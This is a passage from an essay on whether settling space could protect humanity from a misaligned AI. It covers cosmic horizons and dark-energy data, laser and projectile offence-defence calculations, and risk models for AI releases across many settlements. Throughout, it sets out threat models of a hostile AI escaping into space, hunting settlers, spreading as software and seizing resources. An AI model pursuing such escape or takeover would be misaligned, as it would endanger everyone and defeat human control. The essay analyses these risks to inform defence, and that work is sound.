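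Olson's limit could still remove one motive for pursuit, the fear of attack, because settlers who established themselves beyond R₁ could never send anything back. If they travelled at half the speed of light, they would reach that distance, about 5.5 billion light-years, after about 19 billion years. An AI that cared only about its home could then safely ignore them. But it would have good reason to catch them before then, because they could still turn round or stop somewhere closer. An AI that also valued its colonies would have to consider the harm that settlers could do there.

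### Settlements that sleep until they are isolated

One proposal would use the horizon without requiring people to stay awake and keep ahead of a threat. Humanity would send life to every galaxy cluster within reach, keep it dormant for about 100 billion years and wake it once cosmic expansion had separated the clusters. The proposal is aimed at vacuum collapse, a hypothetical disaster that would spread at the speed of light, on the reasoning that a plan that works against this would also work against lesser dangers such as an AI takeover. If there were 10 million isolated civilisations, ending all life would take 10 million separate disasters.

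If the 10 million civilisations were truly independent, about 100 would probably survive even if each had a 99.999 per cent chance of destroying itself. The 10 million figure is rough, rounded down from chatbots' estimates of 1.5 million to 150 million, but a few thousand civilisations would be enough for most purposes.

Dormancy does solve one problem. For tens of billions of years after the ships arrived, an AI built in one cluster could still spread to others. If everyone in every cluster stays dormant until the clusters can no longer reach one another, nobody can build an AI while it could still spread between them.

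Sleeping would not protect settlers in a distant galaxy cluster from an AI that comes from Earth, and nobody there would be awake to resist it. An AI could leave the Milky Way at any time in the next 100 billion years and still reach the Virgo cluster, which is about 50 million light-years away. To reach a cluster 10 billion light-years away, it would have to leave within about eight billion years. Everyone who stayed at home would therefore have to sleep as well, or go all that time without creating an AI that spreads through space.

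The proposal also includes very fast ships to carry life beyond the reach of a disaster on Earth. It assumes that ships averaging 99 per cent of light speed would be safe after a million years, but the escape condition gives 166 million. For ships at 99.99999 per cent of light speed, the proposal gives 1,000 years, which is much closer to the correct figure of about 1,650. The 1,650-year figure applies only to a ship that maintains its speed. A ship that launched at this speed and then coasted would need a head start of nearly eight million years to stay ahead of a light signal. The errors arise partly because the proposal uses a roughly rounded Hubble radius as the event horizon.

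Waking everyone after 100 billion years would also be too early. Ships at near-light speed could get to 99 per cent of all reachable galaxies by then, but clusters up to about 50 million light-years apart, in comoving distance, would still be within reach of each other. It would be safer to wake everyone at Ord's estimated start of the era of isolation. The extra wait would be small compared with the time remaining, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

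A harder problem is who would look after the sleepers. Under the proposal, machines without intelligence could take stars apart in the meantime to save the stars' fuel. Machines that can dismantle stars, maintain a dormant population and wake it on time would be very powerful, and they would have to work unsupervised for several times the present age of the universe. They would probably follow the same plans and run the same software everywhere. A fault in that software could ruin every cluster, even though no signal could pass between clusters.

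### What happens to the horizon if dark energy weakens

Every escape described so far requires the universe's expansion to keep accelerating. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) points out that a future event horizon exists only in an accelerating universe. If the acceleration ended for good, the comoving distance light covers each year would shrink too slowly for the total to stay finite. In a universe whose expansion is governed by matter, the scale factor a(t) grows as t^(2/3), so the total comoving distance light can cover grows as t^(1/3), without limit.

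*Percolation of 'Civilisation' in a Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2023) models a civilisation that spreads from cell to cell through space. With constant dark energy, a horizon stops it before it fills every cell, but in a universe dominated by matter it fills them all. In that second case, an AI faster than the people fleeing it would always catch them eventually, and an equally fast one could reach every galaxy they could.

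The outcome depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. In ΛCDM, dark energy is constant and w is exactly −1. Ord explains that if w stayed anywhere between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would keep accelerating and an AI's reach would still have some limit. If w stayed above −1/3, there would be no limit. If it stayed below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", and a settlement in the Milky Way would move beyond an AI's reach only shortly before both were destroyed.

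Recent measurements give some reason to think that w is changing. The most important come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies to trace how fast the universe expanded at different times. In 2025, according to *ΛCDM* (2025), the DESI team combined its data with other observations and found evidence for varying dark energy at three to four sigma. Sigma measures how unlikely a result would be by chance alone, and physicists usually want five sigma before claiming a discovery.

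The evidence for varying dark energy has since weakened slightly. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added a more precise measurement of the universe as it was about 11 billion years ago, based on how hydrogen absorbs the light of distant quasars. When DESI data are combined with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, varying dark energy fits better than constant dark energy at 2.7 sigma, a discrepancy that would arise by chance about once in 140 times. With supernovae included, the figure is 3.2 sigma, or about once in 700. The new measurement agrees with constant dark energy and is about two sigma from the varying model that best fits the DESI and microwave data.

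The evidence that dark energy varies also depends on which data are analyzed. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference for varying dark energy from DESI alone, but a 2.8 sigma preference when data from the cosmic microwave background were included. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further evidence from a supernova catalogue that dark energy is changing. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another major galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either.

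None of this shows that the universe's expansion has already stopped accelerating. A Yonsei University team suggested in 2025 that it had, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that conclusion.

The future is much less certain than the present. DESI's researchers describe dark energy with the formula

w(a) = w₀ + (1 − a)wₐ

where w₀ is today's value and wₐ sets how fast it changes. With supernovae included, Adame and colleagues find a w₀ of about −0.82 and a wₐ of about −0.65. If the formula held indefinitely, w would keep rising as space expanded. Dark energy would fade, and the acceleration would end in about nine billion years. There would then be no event horizon at all, and settlers who had set out for the edge of the affectable universe would find that an AI could follow them there.

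That extrapolation deserves little confidence. The formula is a convenient summary of the past, and *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) criticises its "odd asymptotic behavior", in which w grows to ever larger positive values. Other models fit the same history but behave differently later. Dark energy could also decline, then settle at a lower constant density. The horizon would then still exist but be farther away, and escape would require a proportionally longer head start.

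A worse possibility is that the expansion will reverse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) models dark energy as a field that stayed nearly still for most of cosmic history and has recently begun to roll towards a state of lower energy. Fitted to DESI and other data, the model gives a 93.8 per cent probability that this state has negative energy. If it does, the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. Settlers beyond an AI's reach would be caught in the collapse along with the AI, although the model does not predict when this would happen.

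The 93.8 per cent applies only within that model and depends on its starting assumptions. The best-fitting version belongs to the other 6.2 per cent and requires the field to have started extraordinarily close to a point of balance, which nobody can explain. Gialamas also found that in the first year of DESI data, leaving out 194 nearby supernovae removed most of the evidence that dark energy is changing. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a "remote possibility".

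Better data should settle whether dark energy has changed so far. The latest published DESI results use three years of observations, and *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology* (Lee, 2026) shows part of a map that covers five. But even a perfect record of the past could not guarantee how dark energy will behave later. Settlers who relied on the horizon would be assuming that the acceleration will last well over 100 billion years, and it has lasted about six billion so far.

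## Whether a settlement could defend itself

Settlers might be able to hold off an AI that can reach them. A conflict is defence-dominant when holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it, and there are good reasons to expect this of wars across great distances. If those reasons are sound, the fifth premise of the reply to the insurance argument is false, at least for some settlers.

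The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a detailed case for defence in a November 2025 essay. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold it in 2026. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a different civilisation, which uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can send laser beams, fast projectiles, or ships that stop and fight.

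### Lasers

Wiblin describes an attacker whose Dyson swarms all fire at one planet-sized target and deliver about 10^35 watts. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, so the combined beam would do it in about two milliseconds. (Both accounts give microseconds, which is too short.) The victims would get no warning, because no light from the attack could reach them before the beam did.

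The attacker's difficulty is knowing where to aim. Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a target at distance L changes its speed by Δv just after the light that the attacker sees has left it, the beam misses by

2LΔv ÷ c

A change of one metre per second, slower than walking pace, puts the target 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expects it. The attacker would need about 600 trillion Earth-sized spots to cover a circle of that radius. Stars and planets can't dodge, so anything built around them remains exposed.

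Even a perfect laser beam spreads as it travels, an effect called diffraction. To hold a spot of radius r at distance L with light of wavelength λ, the attacker needs a mirror of width

D = 2λL ÷ (πr)

The mirror's width, D, must be about 2.4 million kilometres, or 1.7 times the width of the Sun, to focus one-micrometre light on an Earth-sized spot 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge assumed that mirrors thousands of kilometres wide would be enough. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of the essay's physics, points out this mistake but overestimates the width needed. For a spot a few hundred kilometres across, it gives a width of 10^14 to 10^15 metres, while its own formula gives about 10^11 metres.

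A civilisation with the resources of a whole galaxy could probably still build a mirror large enough to focus light on an Earth-sized spot, since the mirror would have only a ten-thousandth of the area of a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance. But it would have to keep the surface aligned to a fraction of a micrometre across a width that light takes eight seconds to cross. The check therefore shows that the strongest weapon in the essay would be much harder to build, which strengthens the case for defence between galaxies. It weakens that case for settlers closer to home, because the width of the mirror shrinks in proportion to the distance.

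| Target | Round trip for light | Miss if the target changes speed by 1 m/s | Mirror for an Earth-sized spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat in the next galaxy | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 2.4 million km |
| Habitat near Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 270,000 km | 4 km |
| Habitat 100 times as far away as the Sun | 28 hours | 100 km | 1.5 m |
| Habitat near Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 360 m | 5 mm |

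A town on Mars could not move even 360 metres to avoid a beam. A mirror 35 metres wide in Earth orbit could focus a beam onto a spot two kilometres across on Mars when the planet is closest to Earth. Lighting that spot a hundred times as strongly as the Sun lights the Earth would take about 430 gigawatts, or 2 per cent of humanity's present energy use. An AI would have to divide the power among many mirrors to keep them from melting. A dark surface under the beam could exceed 900 °C. The settlers might survive underground, but their solar panels and radiators would have to stay outside, where the beam could reach them.

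### Projectiles

A fast projectile does its damage through kinetic energy. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-tonne projectile moving at half the speed of light has the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and small engines, so it can search for its target as it approaches and steer until impact.

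Distance also gives the defender time. A projectile that crosses from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. From Proxima, the gap would be less than six months. Wiblin points out that the defender only has to deflect the projectile. A laser can blind its sensors and push it off course by boiling material off one side, and space is so empty that it will then probably hit nothing.

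The push needed depends on how early the defender begins. To miss a target 100 kilometres in radius, a projectile 4,000 seconds away has to gain 25 metres per second sideways. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that giving a million-tonne projectile this push takes about 10^20 joules. Over 4,000 seconds, that is more than a thousand times humanity's present rate of energy use. But accelerating the projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes at least 10^26 joules, so the defender still needs only about a millionth of the attacker's energy. The defender probably needs even less, because vapour leaving the surface pushes much harder than light does.

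An attacker can respond in several ways. The projectile can steer back on course, though it will run out of fuel long before the defender runs out of sunlight. It can break up near the target into a cloud of smaller pieces, each of which the defender must deflect separately. The attacker can also send thousands of projectiles at once, mixed with decoys. These tactics make defence harder, especially for a defender with few lasers.

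The calculations are much less favourable for a small settlement. Deflecting a one-tonne projectile under the same conditions would take 25 gigawatts for more than an hour, the output of about 25 large power stations. The settlers would also have to detect the projectile in time. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as good as Hubble might detect a ship like Daedalus, heading for the Earth at 12 per cent of light speed, only 12 to 24 hours before impact. An attacker who wanted surprise would make the ship harder to see.

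### Ships that have to stop

To capture a settlement rather than destroy it, an AI has to send craft that can slow down when they arrive. A braking rocket points its exhaust at the defenders. In Wiblin's account, an intergalactic fleet would be visible for thousands of years as it slowed, and its ships would be complicated enough for a modest laser to cripple them. Any survivors would face a civilisation with all its factories close by, while their own supplies were millions of light-years away. A magnetic sail would save fuel, but according to *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* it would glow with radiation as it slowed.

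Defenders could see a large ship braking more easily than a small one. Freitas's heavy replicating ship would release about 3 × 10^21 joules from its fuel. If it took six months to stop, its engine would average about 200 terawatts, ten times humanity's energy use. Armstrong and Sandberg's 20-kilogram fusion probe, arriving at half the speed of light and also braking for six months, would average about 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Settlers with telescopes like today's could easily miss it. The claim that invaders must reveal themselves is therefore much stronger for a fleet than for the tiny replicator that an AI might prefer to send.

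Millidge does allow for such probes late in a war. After beams and projectiles had damaged the defender's sensors, replicators could land among the wreckage and build weapons there. They would then fight with delays of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions.

### The recommended defence

Millidge mainly advises defenders to stop living in predictable places. The defender would take hydrogen out of the stars and share it among billions of mobile habitats, giving each enough fuel for billions of years of fusion. The habitats would change their orbits at random every few thousand years. The defender would treat anything that has to stay near a star as expendable, and would keep spare factories switched off and cold in obscure orbits. Wiblin quotes the line that attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

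*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) similarly argues that a society could be sure of surviving war only by leaving planets and star systems and spreading through the space between them. (A Type III society uses the energy of a whole galaxy.)

Dispersal would slow a civilisation down and leave it with somewhat less energy, because computers packed closely together can compute faster than the same computers scattered over light-years, and a Dyson swarm collects a star's energy more efficiently than a fleet of habitats can. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* adds that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, so dispersal wouldn't hide them. That is true, but the heat an attacker detects reveals only where a habitat was, and the defence relies on the attacker not knowing where it will be next. The critique has a better objection to Millidge's idea of sheltering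 behind a black hole, whose gravity would bend light around it and focus some of that light on the people behind.

The habitats would also need warning of an attack. Telescopes and probes far outside the galaxy would look for anything too large or too fast to be natural. Clouds of dust along the likely approaches would damage projectiles and make them flash. A second network would watch the interior for replicators that had slipped through. Because a single missed replicator could multiply, this network would have to work almost perfectly, even under bombardment.

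The last part of the defence is the ability to strike back. Korhonen argues from the Cold War that this could prevent attacks altogether. In 1954 an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it became too dangerous. The United States never did so, partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through, and losing even one city was unacceptable. In a war between stars, a victim would have decades to prepare its counterattack, so it would not need to keep its weapons on constant alert.

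Korhonen applies the argument to wars between colonies and home worlds as well as between species, but the threat of retaliation would do little to protect a young settlement. If the settlers could not yet retaliate but might later be able to, an AI would have the same reason to attack early that the American planners had. An AI with copies in many places would also lose less from the destruction of one copy than a government would from the destruction of a city.

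### From two galaxies to one town on Mars

Millidge's result depends on distance, preparation and two equally capable sides. He expects attack and defence to be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with the defender keeping only a small advantage. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* calls the assumption of equal sides circular, since real opponents will usually be unequal. Wiblin says that humanity is "at a maximally vulnerable point" while it stays clustered around the Earth, Mars or a Dyson sphere. He is considering an attack by a distant alien civilisation, which he thinks very unlikely within the next thousand years. An AI on Earth would be far closer and would already know where everybody lived.

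A cheap defence can make up for some inequality. Suppose that holding a settlement costs k times less than taking it, and that the AI's industry is M times as large as the settlers'. If both sides commit everything, the settlers can hold out while M is smaller than k. If the AI's industry doubles every a years and the settlers' every b years, their advantage lasts for

log2(k/M) ÷ (1/a − 1/b)

years. The table again assumes that the AI's industry doubles every year and the settlers' every four.

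| Cost advantage of defence | AI's industry at the start | How long the settlers can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Equal | 9 years |
| 100 times | 1,000 times larger | Already lost |
| 1 million times | Equal | 27 years |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times larger | 13 years |

Even a millionfold advantage would last less than three decades against an industry that grew this much faster. If both industries grew at the same rate, the advantage would never run out. Two mature galaxies would meet that condition because neither has anywhere left to grow, but a town on Mars and an AI with the Earth's factories almost certainly would not.

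*Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a misaligned AI could also reach the town as a signal, which lasers could not stop. Millidge sets computer attacks aside, expecting cryptography to favour the defender when both sides are equally advanced. That is little reassurance for settlers who run software written on Earth and face an attacker more capable than any of their programmers.

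### The case that attack wins

Jordan Stone, the doctoral student who wrote *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, thinks Millidge's side is wrong about the long run. Stone cannot imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studies the defences it faces and redesigns itself to beat them, using weapons such as interstellar lasers. Stone expects that technology at its limits will include a weapon that nothing can stop, and the clearest candidate is vacuum collapse.

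Stone acknowledges that this is a minority view and is very uncertain about it. Stone also accepts that defenders of star systems may have the advantage in the short term, perhaps until a civilisation can use its star's entire energy output. This largely reverses Millidge's view that defence is weakest for young civilisations and strongest for mature ones.

The example of the clever probe is not decisive, because defenders can redesign their defences too and would have local factories, while the probe would have only what it had carried or built. Vacuum collapse is a better example, if physics permits it. But it would destroy the attacker's resources along with the victims', so it is a threat mainly from an AI whose goal is destruction itself. An AI whose goal is to take the settlers' energy and metal would have to use other methods, and for those Millidge's comparison of the resources needed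 for attack and defence still matters.

### Settling space before a hostile AI does

Space might also matter before any AI controls the Earth, while friendly and hostile AIs are still competing. The forum essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a scenario in which governments, armies or companies control the friendly AIs and have no interest in settling space. A hostile AI escapes into space and gathers resources undisturbed. It could then build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large asteroid towards the planet, and AIs confined to the ground could not stop either attack.

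The essay turns this into a "minimum viable defense theorem". If resources can buy a decisive military advantage, the defenders must control enough of them to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the rest. The essay offers no proof, but a simple version follows from the cost comparison. If defence is k times cheaper than attack, the friendly side needs at least this share of all the resources within reach:

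1 ÷ (k + 1)

If defence has no advantage over attack, a defender needs half of the Sun's output to be secure. With a hundredfold advantage, it needs about 1 per cent. The Earth receives so little of that output that an AI which stayed on the planet and relied on sunlight would be secure against a hostile Dyson swarm only if defence had an advantage of more than two billion to one.

One reader replied that the friendly AI would not have to wait for the swarm. Large, thin structures in space are fragile, so a cheap projectile from Earth could wreck a giant laser during construction. The side with Earth's industry should therefore win in the early stages. The author tended to agree but answered that a hostile AI could build further out. Distance would give the AI more warning of an attack, but would also slow its growth if it relied on sunlight, which is about 27 times weaker at Jupiter than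 at Earth.

The reader's point also applies when the hostile AI is on Earth. A friendly AI's first mines and power stations in orbit would be equally fragile, and so would the settlements beside them. Going to space early helps only if the builders can protect their work while it is small, or if nobody on Earth is yet both able and willing to destroy it.

Jordan Stone has argued in later forum discussions that a weaker power on Earth could overtake a stronger one by starting a Dyson swarm first. The weaker power would have a better chance if it already had mines and factories in space, if its rivals were too busy competing on Earth to respond, or if it could build quietly until it was too far ahead to stop. Stone thinks the owner of a completed swarm would control the long-term future, but also suspects that a much more intelligent AI on Earth could beat a less intelligent one that owned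 a swarm. Industry on Earth has so much room to grow that one side might win outright before space mattered.

### When settlement helps the defence

An advantage for defenders would help settlers most if they arrived before the AI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) notes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, but argues that the advantage might last indefinitely between star systems. Whoever settled a system first, whether people or an AI, could then keep it. On current forecasts, highly capable AI will exist well before any independent settlement does, so people would need enough time without a hostile AI to leave and establish themselves.

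The settlers would also have to spread out. If a habitat moved from Mars to a hundred times the Earth's distance from the Sun, light from Earth would take 28 hours to get there and back. If the habitat also changed its speed by a metre per second at random each day, an attacker would have to light a circle about 100 kilometres in radius to be sure of hitting it. At the same intensity as the attack on the Martian town, this would take 10,000 times as much power, more than 200 times humanity's present energy use. With an ion engine whose exhaust moves at 30 kilometres a second, 50 years of dodging would use up nearly half of the habitat's starting mass, so it would have to refuel from comets. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups in random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years, but that would be far too late if the AI arrives when forecasters now expect.

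Dispersal would not be enough against a much stronger opponent. An AI with a full Dyson swarm could light tens of billions of those 100-kilometre circles at once. The settlers would need industry that grew about as fast as the AI's, and software that could find and repair its own weaknesses as quickly as the AI could exploit them. In practice, they would need an AI of comparable ability on their side. Settlers fleeing a misaligned AI would therefore first have to learn how to make an AI do what its makers intend, which people on Earth had failed to do. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether friendly AI could hold off hostile AI and finds that the answer depends on the kind of attack. It recommends several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses, but concludes that the overall balance remains uncertain even if researchers solve that problem.

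## Whether more settlements mean more places for a dangerous AI to start

Each extra settlement could improve the chance that somebody survives, but it is also one more place where somebody could build a dangerous AI. If an AI released in one settlement could spread to all the others, adding settlements might raise the risk of extinction.

### One release among many

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (June 2025), Jordan Stone argues that settlements around other stars will develop independently because messages between them take years. Any of them might one day release something that spreads through the whole galaxy, such as self-replicating machines, a hostile superintelligence or a vacuum collapse, and one release would be enough. Stone thinks the most likely motive for a release is a wish to end suffering on a galactic scale, but the argument applies whatever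 the motive.

Let q be the probability that one star system makes such a release in a given year. If N systems act independently for T years, the chance that none of them ever does is (1 − q)^(NT). The chance of at least one release is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

Suppose q is one in a billion. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one release is about one in a million for a single system and 63 per cent for a million systems together. The table shows how long it takes for the chance to reach one half.

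| Independent systems | Time until the chance of a release is 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 690 million years |
| 1,000 | 690,000 years |
| 1 million | 690 years |
| 1 billion | 8 months |
| 100 billion | 2.5 days |

A risk that looks negligible in one place can therefore be intolerable across a million places. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković describes a rule of thumb called the asteroid test. Under this rule, a human-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk that people cannot yet avoid, traditionally the one-in-100-million yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. A single system with a q of one in a billion is well below that limit, but ten such systems together reach it, and the combined risk from a million is 100,000 times the limit.

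### When extra settlements start to do harm

As the number of homes grows, the total risk should fall at first, because more homes still protect against local disasters, and then rise. Jordan Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, credits Toby Ord with this observation and infers that some number of settlements must be safest. If each home independently has a 10 per cent chance per century of perishing in a local disaster, and q is again one in a billion per year, the safest number of homes is seven, with a total risk of less than one in a million per century. With a million homes the risk is back up to 9.5 per cent, almost as high as the 10 per cent for a single home.

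One in a billion is optimistic for AI, given Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century. The table below uses the earlier worked case, with a 10 per cent local risk and a 5 per cent risk of a common danger per century. In the last column, every home, not only Earth, has an independent 5 per cent chance of creating the common danger.

| Number of homes | Extinction risk if only Earth can create the danger | Extinction risk if every home can |
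|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 18.6% |

Under the harsher assumption, a second home still helps, but a third cancels nearly all the benefit and a fourth leaves humanity worse off than if it had stayed on Earth.

That assumption is probably too pessimistic for the first towns on Mars, which would use AI from Earth and have few researchers to develop their own. The risk depends on the number of independent developers, and Earth already has several. Keeping everyone on one planet would not reduce N to one, but it would keep all the developers within reach of the same governments.

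### A risk that falls over time

Stone's conclusion that a release is almost certain holds only if q stays above some fixed level. If q falls fast enough that the yearly values of N × q add up to a finite total, the chance of a release over all future time stays below 100 per cent.

Suppose a million systems start with a q of one in a billion, and q then falls by 1 per cent a year. The yearly chances across all the systems add up to 0.1, so the chance that anyone ever releases a dangerous AI is 9.5 per cent. If q instead fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed, the sum would grow without limit and a release would eventually be certain, but the chance would still be only about 3 per cent after a trillion years.

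When N is growing, q has to fall faster to offset that growth. If the number of systems grew by 2 per cent a year while q fell by 1 per cent, the combined yearly risk would keep rising. But no civilisation could grow at a fixed percentage for long, because its frontier cannot move faster than light. The number of settled systems can grow no faster than roughly the cube of the time elapsed, so a steady percentage fall in q would eventually outpace it.

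For example, suppose settlement spreads outwards at a tenth of light speed and people settle every star they reach, including about 15,000 within 100 light-years. If q stays at one in a billion, the chance of a release reaches 63 per cent after about 4,000 years, when there are about a million settled systems. If q instead starts at one in a billion and falls by 1 per cent a year, the chance of a release ever happening is less than one in 100,000.

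Such a fall would be very hard to achieve, because after 4,000 years each system's yearly chance of a release would have to be below one in 10^26. Ordinary caution could not make a release that unlikely. People would need a way to make a release practically impossible, or proof that physics forbids it.

Physics may forbid some of these dangers. In the 2026 essay, Stone puts the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". If the true figure is 50 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe can never exceed 50 per cent, however many systems people settle. A long period without a release should also lower the estimate. If a million systems went a thousand years without one, someone who started with an estimate of 50 per cent and a q of one in a billion should lower that estimate to 27 per cent.

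### Settlements that think alike

The formula also treats every system as an independent source of danger. If all million systems ran the same AI under the same rules, they would tend to behave well or badly together, and the effective N would be close to one. If they fell into 100 groups that each behaved as a unit, the chance of a release in a thousand years would be one in 10,000 instead of 63 per cent.

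One of the best reasons for optimism, according to Stone's later essay, is that advanced civilisations might come to agree on what is right, or at least agree not to do anything that could destroy everyone. Uniformity would leave fewer places where a dangerous AI could start, but shared software would make it easier for that AI to spread.

### A release that others can stop

A release causes extinction only if nobody can stop it. Nobody could stop vacuum collapse, if it is possible at all, but an AI would have to defeat the settlements it reached. If only one release in a thousand could overcome everyone else's defences, the million systems would face a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a thousand years.

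In 2025, Stone expected attack to win in the long run. By February 2026, however, Stone thought that physics probably favoured defence and that self-replicating spacecraft might be easy to stop, unless somebody released them in uninhabited space and they had time to grow. This exception matters because a young interstellar civilisation would have far more empty star systems around it than settled ones. A superintelligent AI might also find a way to trigger vacuum collapse, against which conventional defences would be useless. Without one of these advantages, an AI that started in one system would be much less likely to take the rest.

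### Deudney and Torres on a divided humanity

The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case against settlement in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. Gottlieb summarises six dangers that Deudney expects settlement to create or worsen: war, natural hazards such as asteroids, weaker restraints on technology, tyranny, descendants who have become alien to us, and threats nobody has yet imagined. According to Ian Crawford's 2022 review of the book, Deudney wants humanity to give up colonising other worlds for at least the next several centuries.

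Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* contains little about AI. Its main claim on the subject, according to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, is that Earth could not prevent distant colonies from building an unfriendly AI. Gottlieb replies that colonists would have no reason to relax their laws on superintelligence, because they would know that distance did not protect them from it. Gottlieb also expects superintelligence to arrive before settlement or alongside it, so that settlement would not introduce a new danger.

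The reply shows that most colonies would probably be careful, but Stone's argument requires only one careless colony. Even if people on Earth had built a safe superintelligence, a colony could later build an unsafe one.

Phil Torres drew on Deudney's work in an article for the journal *Futures* and summarised the argument in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Torres expects people on different worlds to grow apart, partly through natural selection but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. They would struggle to understand one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each group would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would take the weapons as a sign that it planned to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma,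 and it can cause war even when everyone wants peace.

Like the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Torres holds that people escape this trap by giving a government a monopoly on force. Such a government would respond too slowly between stars. In one of Torres's examples, people on a planet about 20 light-years away call Earth for help, and Earth sends a force at a quarter of light speed. The force arrives a century after the call. Torres thinks that threats of retaliation would also fail, because a victim could not be sure which of billions of civilisations had attacked. Torres therefore opposes early settlement and writes in *Futures* that "the longer the delay, the better".

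The philosopher John Danaher quotes that line in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) and objects that the argument shows only that war is possible. Like Rendall, Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely, since people 200 light-years apart would not compete for the same resources. This is a good reply about people, but it is weaker against an expansive AI, which would eventually seek its neighbours' resources even if it had little to do with them.

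### Which of Ćirković's replies apply to AI

Ćirković replied to Torres in *Futures* in 2019, arguing that Torres's view of evolution is inconsistent. Torres imagines descendants who have left biology behind but still fight over territory and favour their own kind. Ćirković argues that these habits come from natural selection, so beings who can copy and redesign themselves need not keep them.

This does not help much against AI, because an AI could seize resources as a means to its goals, without any inherited aggression. Ćirković's own reasoning adds to the worry. He imagines one AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and another that does the same with spaceships, and he expects the spaceship maker to win and fill the universe with its values. If he is right, having more AIs with different goals makes it more likely that one of them is highly expansive and displaces the others.

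Ćirković also considers interstellar war implausible. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and at least 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Smaller wars would rarely be worthwhile, because defenders would have an enormous advantage and anyone seeking resources could take them from billions of undefended stars.

Ćirković makes an exception for a "huge technological imbalance", but thinks this highly unlikely between human groups. A superintelligent AI that escaped a settlement's control could create such an imbalance. The undefended stars would make matters worse, because the AI could use them to build up its strength before attacking. His reply therefore holds only if the other settlements have AI of similar ability.

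He adds that anyone who wanted to spread an ideology would find it easier to transmit self-reproducing software than to send an army. An AI could use the same method. Ćirković expects defences against such software to improve, as they have against computer viruses. But people learned to stop computer viruses by studying attacks they survived, and they might not survive the first attack by a superintelligent AI.

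Ćirković objects on moral grounds that Torres's reasoning would also justify repression on Earth. If diversity leads to war, and preventing war justifies keeping people off other worlds, then it also justifies suppressing diversity on Earth, where people will redesign themselves too and enemies live much closer together. He blames the worst crimes in history on attempts to impose uniformity.

A ban on dangerous AI would not require suppressing diversity, because it could target one kind of machine and leave people's bodies, beliefs and governments alone. The objection applies more strongly to enforcing the ban, because somebody would have to watch everyone capable of building the machine. If building one came to require little equipment, that could mean watching almost everyone, on Earth as well as in space.

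Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all settlements alike, a criticism that applies equally well to the argument about AI. A common authority could work within the solar system. In a review of *Dark Skies*, Crawford points out that messages can now cross the solar system in much less time than they took to cross the thirteen American states in 1787. Crawford proposes a federal world government that would include space settlements from the start. If that government could regulate AI on Earth, it could probably do so on Mars. Stone's large values of N apply only to settlements around other stars, where the same government would learn of a violation years too late.

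### Oversight that travels with the settlers

Stone therefore proposes that people design a system of government before they leave for other stars. It would have to meet six requirements:

1. It spreads with humanity, or ahead of it, to every place that people can reach.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
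4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has enough power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can find emerging alien civilisations and work with them or become part of their government.

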